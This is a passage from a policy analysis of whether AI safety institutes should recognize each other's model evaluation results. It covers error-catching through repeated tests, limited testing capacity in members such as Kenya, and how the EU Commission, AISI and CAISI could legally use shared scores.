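Selective disclosure works less well for capability elicitation. Adan, Guest and Araujo say institutes might not want to share elicitation techniques, because others could use them to build more powerful systems. But if AISI reports 60% and another institute gets 40% on the same test, and neither may describe its prompts, they can't tell whether one of them made a mistake. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) therefore argues for always sharing some kinds of information, always withholding others, and deciding case by case about the rest.

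Visitors with security clearance could inspect the prompts and questions on site. This would probably be enough for close allies, some of whom already share intelligence, but it is harder to imagine it working for all ten members. It would also mean that fewer people see the questions, so mistakes would be more likely to go unnoticed. Expert mathematicians vetted FrontierMath's problems and still missed errors in many of them, and there is no reason to expect secret chemistry questions to have fewer.

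Developers might also be less willing to let an institute test their models if they knew it would pass the results on, as Adan, Guest and Araujo point out. Another obstacle is that some of the most useful findings concern versions that the public never sees. According to CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. Another country could not check that finding on the released model, so it would have to trust AISI's account or get access to the earlier version.

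### Fewer tests, fewer chances to notice a mistake

If Singapore alone had run the maths test in 2024 and the British and American institutes had recognized its result, all three would have used a score that was 6.3 points too low.

When institutes stop repeating each other's tests, they lose a way to catch errors. Suppose, for illustration, that each institute makes a serious error in 5% of its evaluations. If one institute tests a model and nine accept the score, all ten are wrong 5% of the time, with no second result to reveal the error. If two institutes test it independently, there is a 9.5% chance that exactly one of them is wrong, and their disagreement will usually reveal the error. The chance that both are wrong is only 0.25%, though it is higher if they share software.

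Institutes could keep some of this protection by repeating a sample of each other's evaluations, but a small random sample would often miss serious errors. If two of an institute's 20 evaluations contain serious errors and its partners repeat four at random, they have about a 37% chance of picking at least one of the flawed evaluations. Repeating ten would raise this to 76%, but would also eliminate much of the saving.

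Institutes would do better to choose which tests to repeat based on how much harm an error could do. A second institute could always test a model whose score is close to a limit that triggers precautions, or whose result would make governments less cautious. It should preferably use its own questions and software. One test may be enough for a routine result that changes nobody's decision.

Governments already rely on foreign results without any of these precautions. CEPA reports that governments, industry and researchers depend on AISI's evaluations of more than 30 models. A formal arrangement could at least require an institute that discovers an error in a score to notify everyone who has used it.

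Relying on one institute is risky even if that institute makes no errors. For 17 days in September 2026, AISI had no access to new American models. Any country that had closed its own testing team and relied on British results would have had nothing to recognize during that time. The Future Society had warned about this danger two years earlier, and it is a good reason for at least two or three institutes to keep the ability to run every important kind of test.

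### Members that cannot check

Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs in the Network's joint exercises. If they joined a recognition arrangement now, they would mostly accept results from wealthier or more experienced institutes without being able to reproduce them.

Countries with little testing capacity can still benefit from recognition. Many governments recognize Common Criteria certificates without issuing any. Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed a similar arrangement for the Network, with full membership for countries with established institutes and associate membership for those at an earlier stage. A small country could then use the public list to decide whose scores to trust, which is better than relying on an institute's reputation.

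However, the experienced institutes may test things that matter less elsewhere. Adan and colleagues report that automated graders in the July 2025 exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If a Kenyan ministry accepted a good safety score based on English prompts, or on an automated grader that is unreliable in Kiswahili, it might believe a chatbot was safe for its citizens when nobody had properly checked. It could not correct this mistake just by reading the foreign report more carefully.

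Recognition could also widen the gap between AISI and newer institutes. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 overview by the European think tank CFG, reports that some developers said they had chosen to work with AISI because it did the best work. If other governments accept AISI's results, developers have even less reason to give a newer institute access, and that institute gets fewer chances to improve.

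Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant in a joint test direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part. They find that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no documented computers of its own for evaluations. Other members could lend it computing time. A first comparison would not need much if the frozen model were small. For example, a speech recognition study by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI used only about 20 hours of processor time on powerful AI chips. Evaluating a large agent would need far more computing time, but an institute could earn a narrower entry first.

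The public list could also include skills other than running models. Kenya's staff have judged responses in Kiswahili, and a comparison could measure how consistently they and other Kiswahili speakers judge them. Kenya's institute might then become the one whose Kiswahili verdicts the others accept. It would supply results as well as use them, although it would still need to run models itself before it could check an English cyber score.

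### Who would use a recognized result?

In their founding mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called themselves "technical organisations". Most of them can advise on decisions about a model but cannot make them, so the value of recognition depends on who receives the result and what the law lets the recipient do with it.

The European Commission has the most power. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act, and its AI Office can demand information from developers and penalise them. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The article doesn't provide for recognizing results that a foreign institute obtained for its own purposes, but it doesn't forbid the Commission from considering them.

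The Commission could therefore use a British score to decide which model to examine first, or which dangerous skill to test. To fine a developer, it would need evidence that could survive a challenge in court, since an informal arrangement between institutes could not remove the developer's right to contest that evidence. A score without logs would be a weak basis for a penalty, so the Commission would probably want the full records or its own test.

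A developer could also submit a British result itself. Thurnherr and colleagues expected AISI's evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to help companies demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The AI Office would still decide whether the evidence was sufficient. With this route, AISI would not have to pass confidential results to a regulator without the company's agreement, but companies would have little reason to submit results that made them look bad.

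AISI and CAISI can legally accept a result more easily than they can share one. Neither has a general power to stop a release. *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) reports that CAISI signed agreements on 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before release. The developers may provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI could rely on a published British score when planning such a test, because the score would not trigger any legal duty. However, confidentiality terms or national security rules may prevent CAISI from passing its own results to AISI.

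The independent evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 might see more of a model than any foreign institute, but a recognition arrangement between governments would not bind them, and their contracts would determine what they could disclose. They are free to use an institute's published results, for example to skip a test that AISI has already run well and spend the time on something that requires access to the company's internal systems. Governments could read the evaluators' reports, but would have no entry in the public list to judge them by unless the Network opened its comparisons to private evaluators.
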